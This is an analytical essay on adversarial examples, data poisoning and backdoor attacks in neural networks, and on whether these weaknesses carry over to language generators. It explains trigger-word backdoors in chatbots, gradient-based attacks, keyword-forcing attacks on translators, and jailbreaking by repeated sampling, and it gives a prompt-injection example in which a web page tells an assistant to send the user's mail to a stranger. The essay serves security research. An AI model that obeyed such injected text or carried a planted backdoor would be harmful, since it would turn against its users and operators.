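# Adversarial and poisoning weaknesses of neural networks and the case for securing language generators

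## The argument from fragile networks to language generators

A neural network is a computer program that uses many numerical weights to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Some networks are classifiers, which give each input one label, such as "spam" or "stop sign", from a fixed list. Language generators instead write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They include translation systems, chatbots, and agents, which can also take actions such as browsing the web or running commands on a computer. People can deliberately make either kind of network fail, and adversarial machine learning is the study of how they do it and how to stop them. Most of its early findings concern classifiers. These findings may not carry over to language generators, and researchers sometimes address that question in a single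 sentence.

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) opens its abstract with one such sentence. It says that the "frustratingly fragile nature" of neural networks leaves text generators prone to backdoor attacks, which let an attacker make them produce malicious sequences. A backdoor is misbehaviour that a network learns in training and shows only when a trigger is present. In the paper's example, a shop's chatbot answers with sexist or offensive remarks when a customer's message contains a trigger word. The paper likens this to Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to repeat abuse in 2016. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, starts from nearly the same premise. It cites work on image classifiers for the claim that networks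 are "extremely fragile", then tests its own attack on text classifiers.

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Neural networks fail under crafted inputs and under poisoned training data.
2. Language generators are neural networks, and developers train them in the same way.
3. When a language generator fails, the result reaches people as text or sets off an action.
4. Therefore developers need to secure language generators.

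Controlled experiments can test premise 1, and researchers have run many. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) count more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Theory can explain why the failures happen, which gives some idea of whether to expect them in networks that nobody has attacked yet.

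The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which combines the fact that generators are trained networks with the prediction that they will therefore fail as classifiers do. Analysis can work out what should change when the output is a long sequence instead of one label, but experiments on generators are needed to find out what does change. Sun and colleagues themselves call the attack and defence of generators "fundamentally different" from the same work on systems that predict a single label. This is in slight tension with their opening line, which infers the generators' weakness from the weakness of neural networks in general.

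Premise 3 can only be established by observing deployed systems. A laboratory experiment usually ends when the model has printed the bad sentence, so it does not show whether someone read it or other software acted on it. The conclusion also requires that these systems can be secured at a bearable cost. Tests of defences provide evidence about this but cannot settle it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs cryptographers rely on, so developers adopt protections because they appear to work. How much risk to accept is also partly a matter of judgement, and they decline to recommend a level.

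### Attacks in use and attacks in training

The field basically divides attacks by when the attacker acts. Once a network is in use, the attacker uses a crafted input, which is any input made to cause a failure. Spammers were early users of this method. Suppose a filter blocks a message that offers "cheap pills". The sender changes the words to "ch3ap p1lls" and adds a few lines about a project meeting, and the message gets through the unchanged filter. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, describe both tricks, disguising suspicious words and adding words that belong to legitimate mail.

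Crafted inputs include several different kinds of attack. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, usually by an optimisation procedure, so that the model errs although a person sees no relevant difference. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to break the rules its developers gave it. Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, so that it follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, a web page might contain a line telling a summarising assistant to send the user's mail to a stranger. Results about small, unnoticeable changes do not automatically apply to jailbreaks, which can be several paragraphs long and look outlandish to anyone who reads them.

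In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Developers usually train a modern language generator in two stages, first pretraining it on a vast body of text, much of it from the internet, and then post-training it to be a useful and safe assistant or agent. An attacker may be able to tamper with the data for either stage. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (Omar, 2023) describes a small example, an experiment by Azizi and colleagues on a review classifier. They inserted the word "screenplay" into some of the negative reviews, relabelled those reviews as positive and trained the network on the result. The network still classified a review that called a film "graceless and devoid of merit" as negative, with 91% confidence. With "screenplay" inserted before "merit", it classified the same review as positive, with 95% confidence.

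### What poisoned data can do

The "screenplay" experiment planted a backdoor, but an attacker may want something cruder, such as making a model useless to everyone. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning. A poisoned spam filter, for example, might block ordinary mail until its owner switches it off. Targeted poisoning affects only a few chosen inputs, so the filter might misjudge one company's mail while handling everyone else's correctly. A backdoored filter would pass any message that contained the attacker's code word.

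These differ a good deal in how easily a developer would notice them. General degradation shows up when the developer runs the trained model on examples held back from training, which is the most ordinary test. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) discuss an earlier attack on networks that many users train together, in which poisoning 10% of the data made the network get a chosen class wrong 99% of the time. They note that a held-out test would have exposed the attack and nobody would have deployed the model. A backdoored model passes that test because the testers do not know the trigger.

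This concealment requires the attacker to act twice. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later inputs. With the shop chatbot imagined by Sun and colleagues, the attacker would have less need to control the inputs if the trigger were a common word, because customers would type it themselves. But the triggers in their experiments are strings like "cf" and "mn", which customers would hardly ever type.

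Triggers can be something other than words. Zhou and colleagues show four methods applied to one short negative film review. One inserts the string "tq", another rewrites the review in a fixed sentence pattern, and a third swaps words for rough synonyms. Their own method adds a follow-on sentence that a language model wrote specifically for that review. All four change the classifier's output from negative to positive.

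### Threat models and measures

How much any of this matters to a given developer depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, who studied malicious PDF files that try to slip past a detector, put theirs almost entirely into one line of mathematics:

choose x to minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ D

Here x₀ is the original malicious file, x the altered one, and g(x) the detector's score, which is high for files that look malicious. The function d measures how far the attacker has changed the file, and D is the most change allowed. The attacker wants to minimise g. If she knows enough about the detector, she can compute g itself. Otherwise she can only estimate it, using a substitute detector that she has trained on similar files. D and some practical limits restrict what she can change. For example, she can add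 content to a PDF fairly easily, but removing it tends to break the file.

In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the system, while in a black-box attack she can do little more than send inputs and look at the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence, and a defence tested only against non-adaptive attacks has not been tested rigorously.

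The same experiment can be alarming or nearly irrelevant depending on these assumptions. Gu and colleagues assume that the attacker does all the training for a client, who checks only the accuracy of the returned model. That is a fair description of buying a model from an untrustworthy supplier. An attacker who can only plant a few pages on the web, hoping that a developer collects them, has far less power, and researchers would have to show separately that a few pages are enough.

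The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, by a stated test. For a classifier, the test is simply whether the label changed as intended. On a standard set of film-review sentences, Zhou and colleagues found that an older method, which inserts rare words, succeeded 100% of the time, while accuracy on untouched sentences was 90.7%, against 91.4% for a clean network. However, the inserted words raise perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Average perplexity on that set was 359 for ordinary sentences, 694 for those with a rare word inserted, and only 140 for those with the new, fluent triggers, so a filter looking for improbable text would probably miss the fluent triggers.

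A language generator doesn't produce a single label to check, so Sun and colleagues instead use BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures the overlap in word sequences between a generated text and a reference text. If the reference is the output the attacker wanted, a high score means the attack worked.

### The early results

Systems that handle text were among the first targets of attacks on machine learning. Gu and colleagues trace such attacks back to those on statistical spam filters. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that derives signatures of computer worms, and 2008, against a spam filter.

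In the next well-known step, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov attacked a classifier that is not a neural network and separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. They gave an image of a handwritten digit the wrong label, then adjusted its pixels step by step in whichever direction most increased the classifier's errors, recomputing the classifier each time. In their example runs, a single such image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The training set held only 100 images, so one image was about 1% of it. The attacker also knew all the other training images, an assumption the researchers call generally unrealistic but defend as a worst case. The attack degraded the classifier's performance in general and did not involve a trigger. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*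 (2014), which builds on this work, such attacks can reach classifiers whose owners keep retraining them on data collected in use.

The evasion paper by Biggio, Corona and colleagues dates from 2013 but went online only in 2017. Against a linear support vector machine, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious PDF past the detector. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first. The attack follows the slope of the detector's score downhill, and the networks' scores were so flat over large regions that there was often no slope to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate files, the attack evaded the networks too, so their apparent strength had come largely from the weakness of the first attack. The survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits this work with the first evidence that non-linear malware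 detectors are open to attack in use, contrary to an earlier report.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. For every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. On AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Many of the altered images also misled networks with a different design or different training data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still dates the discovery of adversarial examples to this paper. Whether that is fair to the evasion work of the same year depends on whether the definition requires a change to be hard to see or only small,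 as adding a keyword to a PDF is.

Finding these images took a slow optimisation until Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced it to one cheap step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the network's error on the image x, and the gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases that error. The method shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction, and η is the resulting change. With ε at 0.25, again on a scale from 0 to 1, a network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, which people can still read easily. The researchers attributed this to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. A much simpler linear classifier did even worse in the same test, so the weakness is not limited to deep networks.

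*BadNets* brought backdoors in neural networks to wide attention. Gu and colleagues pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto training images of stop signs and changed the labels to "speed limit". The trained network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images stayed within one percentage point of that of a network trained without the backdoor. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

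Gu and colleagues distinguish backdoors, which an attacker plants, from adversarial examples, which they compare to bugs in an honestly made network. They expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone finds a cure for adversarial examples, because people use networks precisely to recognise properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently. If they are right, "fragile" poorly describes what makes backdoors possible. A network that no small change could fool might still learn from its training data that a yellow square means a speed limit. Premise 1 therefore contains two findings, and evidence that crafted inputs can fool a generator would not show how easily it learns a backdoor.

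## Theory: why small changes fool a network

Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that tiny changes fool image classifiers, but they could only guess at the reason. The reason matters for language generators because a weakness peculiar to photographs would be poor evidence about chatbots, while one that comes from the way networks learn, or from the large number of inputs they take, would make premise 2 more plausible. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the field still has no consensus.

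### The formal definition

To a classifier C, an image x is a long list of pixel values. If C labels x correctly, a change δ turns it into an adversarial example when

C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. There are several ways to measure size. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, while the Euclidean norm is straight-line distance. Salvatore and colleagues use the max norm with ε = 8/255, the most common choice for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as "dog" and "truck". Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so the attacker may move each value by up to eight steps.

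A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which no such δ exists. Nobody can check every possible δ, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack may lower.

The definition uses a small ε as a stand-in for the idea that a person would see no relevant difference. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) note that some researchers also require the true label to stay the same, but they omit this condition from their own definition. The omission hardly matters when pixels change by eight steps of brightness, but it would matter a good deal for text, where inserting "not" can reverse what a sentence means.

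### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the simplest explanation. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If w is the list of weights, changing the input by δ changes the score like this:

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

To raise the score as much as possible, an attacker who may change each input by at most ε adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight. Each change raises the score by ε times the size of that input's weight. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the score rises by ε·m·n in total. If the weights do not shrink as n grows, the same tiny change to each pixel shifts the score more in an image with more pixels.

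A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. If the average weight size is 0.05 and ε is 8/255, the score shifts by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8. That is enough to move the score from −2.4 to +2.4, which raises the probability of "dog" from 8% to 92% if the classifier uses the usual logistic function to convert scores to probabilities.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.05 and a coin toss decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by 8/255, the score typically shifts by only about 0.09. This explains how a classifier can correctly label a grainy photograph but mislabel a cleaner-looking one that an attacker has prepared. It also suggests that training on noisy images should help very little, and Goodfellow and colleagues found roughly that. Their digit-reading network trained with random noise of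 size ε still misclassified 86.2% of their adversarial images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

The same researchers argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough. Designers choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train. Over a short distance, a straight line therefore approximates the network's error, and the gradient plays the role of the weights. The best change is then the easily computed step used in their attack, η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), which they call the fast gradient sign method.

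For logistic regression, a linear classifier with a logistic output, this step is exactly the most damaging change possible within the max-norm limit. One such classifier had an error rate of 1.6% when distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, and the step with ε = 0.25 raised the rate to 99%.

This crude single step also works on deep networks, which is fair evidence that near-linearity causes much of their vulnerability, though it probably isn't the whole explanation. Salvatore and colleagues object that attacks which take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time, beat the single step, but would gain nothing from the extra steps on a truly linear network. The linear account also doesn't explain why training produces weights that let small changes add up.

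### Features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tried to explain that part. Training rewards a classifier for accuracy alone, so it will use any pattern in the data that predicts the label, whether or not people can see the pattern. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

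E[y·f(x)] > 0

A feature is robust if its average correlation with the correct label stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. Furriness is presumably robust. A faint texture spread over thousands of pixels might predict "cat" just as well but be easy to reverse, which would make it useful but non-robust. On this view, an adversarial example reverses non-robust features and leaves the ones people look at unchanged.

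Their main experiment tests whether such features can carry real information. For each CIFAR-10 training image, say a dog, they picked another class, say "cat". They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled, with dogs called cats and trucks called frogs. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

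The new network scored 63.3% when the researchers had picked the wrong classes at random, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original images. If adversarial changes were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful and scored around 10%, the level of chance with ten classes. In a harsher version, the researchers gave every image of a class the same wrong label, such as labeling every dog a cat. The new network still scored 43.7%, whereas a network that relied on visible features would get nearly every test photograph wrong.

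This also helps to explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks that learn from similar data tend to pick up the same invisible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled collection. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that collection.

Other researchers soon challenged parts of this account. Gabriel Goh found that a little of the 63.3% accuracy could come from visible features, because the alterations make those features correlate slightly with the new labels. His objection does not apply to the harsher version of the experiment, where relying on visible features would lead the network to wrong answers. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful, so some adversarial examples seem to be just bugs.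 Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one sufficient cause. The experiment supports that claim well, at least for photographs.

This account is more compatible with the linear one than the word "rival" suggests. A long list of small weights can pick up a faint pattern across 3,072 inputs. Ilyas and colleagues work out a case in which the two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points. The most accurate classifier in that case gives great weight to directions in which the data hardly vary, because even a small difference along them is informative. An attacker who measures size by ordinary distance can therefore change the classifier's score a great deal by moving a point only slightly along such a direction.

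### Geometry in many dimensions

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, training on different data could in principle produce a robust classifier. Some researchers have asked whether the number of values in each input might by itself make that impossible. An image with n pixel values is a point in n-dimensional space, and distances in such spaces behave unintuitively.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. The researchers then searched for mistakes by taking gradient steps along the surface of the inner sphere, and found them at an average distance of only 0.18 from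 a random starting point. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

They also proved that any classifier with some errors must have this problem. If p is its accuracy on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this comes to about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in a million, ten thousand times fewer errors, only raises it to about 0.21.

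Nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one draws it. Errors are farthest from the other points when they all sit in a cap around one pole. Even then, a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, so most points on the sphere are near the cap.

The proof does not apply to a classifier without errors, and such classifiers exist for this task. A simpler network in the same study learned the task perfectly from unlimited data. Bubeck and colleagues point out that measuring a point's distance from the centre gives a robust classifier. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) presents another way to obtain one. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can miss an easy robust solution and still produce a network that makes no errors on random tests.

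Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, looked for limits that hold for any classifier. Suppose several classes lie on one sphere in n dimensions, and the classifier assigns no more than half the sphere to a given class. They proved that a random point from that class is either misclassified already or within ε of a point with a different label, with a probability of at least

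1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n−1)ε²/2)

V is the class's highest density at any point, relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. For a class that covers half the sphere evenly, V is 2. With n = 500 and ε = 0.1, at least 90% of the class's points are misclassified or vulnerable. If the class covers only a thousandth of the sphere, V is at least 1,000, and for the same n and ε the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

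Photographs look much more like the second case. Images of dogs fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel patterns, most of which look like static. Real images also occupy a cube rather than a sphere, since each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for the cube, but it is weak for the max norm. At the usual limit of 8/255, the simplest form of their bound is below zero for every possible class, although a tighter form can help when a class fills very little of the cube. They conclude that the main cause of the weakness is the distribution of the data, not the number of dimensions. Bubeck and colleagues also observe that people seem to classify photographs robustly and with few errors, which is a good reason to doubt that the task is impossible.

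The geometric theorems differ in how much they assume. According to *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), many derive adversarial examples from the errors a classifier makes on ordinary inputs, while a few also cover classifiers that make no such errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the sphere result as "a warning about geometry", which seems about right.

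Geometry can also produce adversarial examples through a network's weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks, a standard design for images, have adversarial examples when their weights are random. Because a random network has learned no features, this result counts against treating non-robust features as the only cause, although a random network's labels are arbitrary.

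### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Even where a robust classifier exists, training may have no practical way to find it. Bubeck and colleagues give four possible reasons why every classifier known in 2018 was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers had not yet found the right algorithm. They argue against the second reason by proving that, under a standard assumption about the data, a fairly small number of examples contains enough information to identify a robust classifier if one exists. The search could still take exponential time.

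Their main result is a task in which computation is the obstacle. Each input consists of d numbers plus one extra, which is 0 for one class and a small value ρ for the other. A linear classifier can easily read the label from the extra number, but an attacker can flip the classifier's answer with a change of size ρ. The remaining d numbers also reveal the label, and disguising it there takes much larger changes. But the label shows up only along certain hidden directions, and in every other direction both classes look like the same random noise. The hidden directions have exponentially many candidates, and even along the right ones, many simple averages are the same for both classes.

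The proof covers algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, measured to a given precision. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, is one of them. Any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries for these averages to find a robust classifier for the task, although it can find a non-robust one quickly. The extra number is a perfect non-robust feature in the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, and the theorem shows that a learner may be unable to find a robust alternative in a feasible number of queries.

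However, the researchers designed the task to be hard. They say the most important open question is whether anything similar holds for natural data, and they note that nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images is. There is also some evidence that better methods help. In 2018, the best defence they knew of scored below 50% on CIFAR-10 under small changes. Eight years later, one of the networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined scored 71%, which is still far from the 95% or so that ordinary networks reach on untouched images.

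### How many dimensions a class fills

The geometric theorems concern the dimensions of the input space or of the data. Salvatore and colleagues instead measured the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, including images that don't look like anything. To sample this set for "cat", they started from random static and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the network's confidence in "cat" until it passed 90%.

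They then estimated how many dimensions the samples fill. One of their two measures is the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Here D is the number of inputs, and the λs are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions. The ratio equals D if the samples vary equally in all directions, and 1 if they vary in only one. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, and about 10 for real photographs of a class. The other measure, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs.

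The gap also appeared in larger models such as CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. The images CLIP matched strongly with "a photo of a bedroom" filled more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions by the participation ratio, and those it matched with a caption of random letters filled about as many.

The researchers argue that a set which fills nearly the whole space must pass close to every image, so a small change is enough to enter it. They support this with a simplified model in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid. In their simulation, the squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 when d was small to about 50 when d was 3,072. For comparison, the squared distance between two random images is 512. The distance shrinks as the argument predicts, but changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves an image by a squared distance of only about 3, which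 is too little to reach the ellipsoid even at 50.

The main test compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% upwards. As the researchers had predicted, more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions. In the most robust networks the participation ratio fell to about 250, still far above the 10 for real photographs. The squared distance from random static to the set rose as the number of dimensions fell, from nearly zero to about 600. In a few classes of the most robust networks, where the ratio was around 80 to 140, the samples began to be recognisable as horses, dogs and deer.

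However, the test is correlational. Nobody reduced the dimension directly to see whether robustness followed, and the training that made these networks robust may have lowered the dimension as a side effect. The correlation also has exceptions. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% still had a participation ratio of 3,016 for its "frog" set. The nearest-neighbour figures are only lower bounds, and the researchers left out networks whose gradients made sampling require too much computation.

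The sampling method might also explain part of the result. Random static varies equally in all directions, so samples that start as static and need little adjustment will almost automatically have a high participation ratio. A network that is easy to fool from static would then get a high dimension estimate for that reason alone. The study's evidence is good that networks confidently label a vast range of images that people would not, but weaker that this is the root cause of adversarial examples.

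### What one poisoned example can do

All these accounts concern changes made when the network is in use. Backdoors need a separate theory because, as Gu and colleagues argued, a network could withstand every small change and still learn a trigger. Earlier theorems suggested that an attacker must control a sizeable share of the training data or know every clean example. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that a single poisoned example can be enough, even for an attacker who has seen none of the clean data.

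Their proof is easiest to follow for a linear classifier with weights f. The attacker picks a random direction and places the poisoned example x_p at a distance r along it, with the label she wants. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given example. With high probability, the cosine of the angle between x_p and each of the n clean examples is therefore below some small number τ. If no clean example is longer than R, the clean data together can pull against the poison with a strength of at most n·τ·R. The attacker makes r large enough to win:

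r > ½ · (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

The training setting C controls how heavily errors count. Above this length, training cannot converge until the poisoned example scores at least 1 for the attacker's label.

To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of x_p to any input. If clean inputs always score between −B and B, adding B times x_p raises the score by at least B. The total cannot fall below zero, so the classifier gives the attacker's label every time.

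The result also covers networks of ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It holds for any fixed number of layers, but with more conditions. The layers must be very wide, and training must keep the weights close to their random starting values. The network must also have no bias terms, the constants that most networks add at each layer, so that doubling an input doubles the output. The attacker can then add so much of x_p that the network responds almost as it would to the poison alone. She also needs to know how quickly the output can change around x_p.

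In both cases the attacker must know the size of the training set, the design of the model, the training method, and limits on the inputs and outputs. This is much less than knowing the whole dataset, but more than a stranger who plants a web page would usually know.

The guarantee can require a very conspicuous poisoned example. With 1,000 training images of 784 pixels, the size of the researchers' own handwritten-digit test, τ must be about 0.14 for a 94% chance that the condition on the angles holds. The poison must then be about 140 times as long as the longest clean image, and no real image could have such pixel values. In experiments, a single, much shorter poisoned example gave a working backdoor in every classifier tested, with at most a modest loss of accuracy on clean data. For a spam filter that used word counts from about 2,000 emails, neither the poisoned example nor the trigger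 was longer than the longest clean example. For CIFAR-10, the poison was also within that limit, but the trigger was about four times as long, which made it conspicuous.

The attack is easier when the clean data have no component in some direction, such as a pixel that is always black. The attacker then needs only r > 1/√C, however large the training set is. On all clean data, a linear model trained to its optimum then behaves exactly as it would have without the poison, so no accuracy test on such data could reveal the backdoor. Someone who inspects the training data might still spot the poisoned example. Peinemann and colleagues say they do not study whether their attack would escape such checks.

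### What the theorems leave out

Most of these results assume inputs that can change by any amount, however small, but text can only change in discrete steps. A writer can replace "cheap" with "inexpensive" but can't move a small fraction of the way from one word to the other. A language generator does turn each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and the linear argument could apply to those numbers. But someone typing a message can only choose among the lists that belong to actual tokens, and the best change according to the formula will usually not produce one of them.

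The mismatch is explicit in some of the theorems. Shafahi and colleagues require the data to have a bounded density, which rules out data concentrated on separate points, such as sequences of tokens. The one-poison proof depends on a random direction and a freely chosen length, and an attacker who can only write sentences controls neither. Peinemann and colleagues suggest that text has enough dimensions to offer many suitable directions, but do not prove it.

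The theorems also mostly assume a single output, usually one label from a fixed list. A generator's choice of the next token is similar, with the vocabulary as the list, so some results might extend to one step of generation. But attackers usually care about the whole reply, and changing one token need not make it harmful. Salvatore and colleagues think it likely that, for any given next token, exponentially many gibberish sequences would lead a language model to predict it with high probability, and they suggest this as a direction for future work. The theorems alone do not establish that text generators are vulnerable to crafted inputs or poisoned data.

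## Analysis: what changes when the output is a long text

A classifier makes one decision about each input, while a language generator may make a thousand to write one reply. Whether that makes the generator easier or harder to attack depends on how those decisions are connected.

A generator writes by repeating a single step. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. This is the standard formula, which Young (2026) uses to analyse safety training in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*:

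P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Here x is the input, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the reply, and the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat, and the model gives "No" a probability of 0.9 as its first token and "Yes" a probability of 0.1. After "No" it will probably write a warning, and after "Yes" it will probably write cooking advice. If an attacker rewords the question so that "Yes" rises to 0.6, most replies will contain cooking advice, even if the rewording has no direct effect on any later step. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes this as the main structural weakness of token-by-token generation, because the model cannot take back a token it has written. The model can still correct itself in later tokens.

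### How many texts would serve the attacker

The simplest argument that length protects a generator is that longer texts have more possible versions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, texts of 20 tokens, compared with ten labels for a CIFAR-10 classifier. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) reason that if each text counts as a label, an attacker has almost no chance of hitting a specific one. They give two reasons why translation and summarisation systems are harder to attack than image classifiers: this one, and the fact that words, unlike pixels, cannot change by tiny amounts.

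The number of possible texts matters if the attacker needs one exact text from a translator, such as a sentence containing a particular account number. It matters much less for a chatbot, which will usually repeat a sentence when asked, so the attacker can get one particular text out of 10⁹⁴ without searching.

Most attackers are also less particular. If only one 20-token text in 10²⁴ were harmful in the way an attacker wants, there would still be 10⁷⁰ of them. Sometimes a single word is enough. Cheng and colleagues give the example of an English sentence about a policeman who helps protesters. If "hilft" (helps) becomes "verhaftet" (arrests) in the German translation, the policeman arrests them instead. To force a keyword k into the output, the attack searches for a small change to the input that minimises

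L = min over t of max{ −ε, max over y ≠ k of z_t(y) − z_t(k) }

where z_t(y) is the model's score for the word y at position t, and ε is a safety margin. The difference on the right turns negative once the keyword beats every other word at position t. The outer minimum selects the position where the keyword is closest to winning, so the word may appear anywhere in the translation. A longer output has more positions, which if anything helps this attacker. Each additional keyword makes the attack harder, since all of them must appear.

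### Many attempts at one request

The number of harmful texts also matters less than how much probability the model gives them. Generators usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same request can get a different reply each time, whereas a classifier normally returns the same label. If a request has a probability p of getting a harmful reply and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful reply in k attempts is

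1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02 and k = 32, the probability of at least one failure is 0.48. A safety test that samples one reply per request would measure a 2% failure rate, while an attacker who samples 32 replies per request would succeed almost half the time.

However, that result holds only if every request has the same p. An average of 2% could also mean that one request in fifty always succeeds and the others never do, in which case 32 attempts are no better than one. If half the requests succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do, 32 attempts succeed for about 36% of requests. A tester therefore needs to sample each request many times, because the average alone does not show how much repeated attempts would help.

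In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested an attack of this kind on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an openly available chatbot from Meta. The attack samples replies while varying the settings that control randomness. It succeeded for 54.9% of the requests in one collection and 84.3% in another. By comparison, the model gave harmful replies to at most 1.5% of the first collection under ordinary settings.

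Ordinary users can also benefit from repetition, for example by sampling many answers to a maths problem and taking the most common one, which filters out occasional mistakes. An attacker needs only one bad reply, though she has to recognise it.

### Errors in a long text

A second calculation suggests that long outputs are fragile even without an attacker. If each token is right with probability 0.999, a text of 1,000 tokens is entirely right with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An attacker who lowered the probability for each token to just 0.998 would cut that to about 0.14. For 10,000 tokens at 0.999, the probability is about 0.00005, which is hard to reconcile with the long, coherent documents language generators now write.

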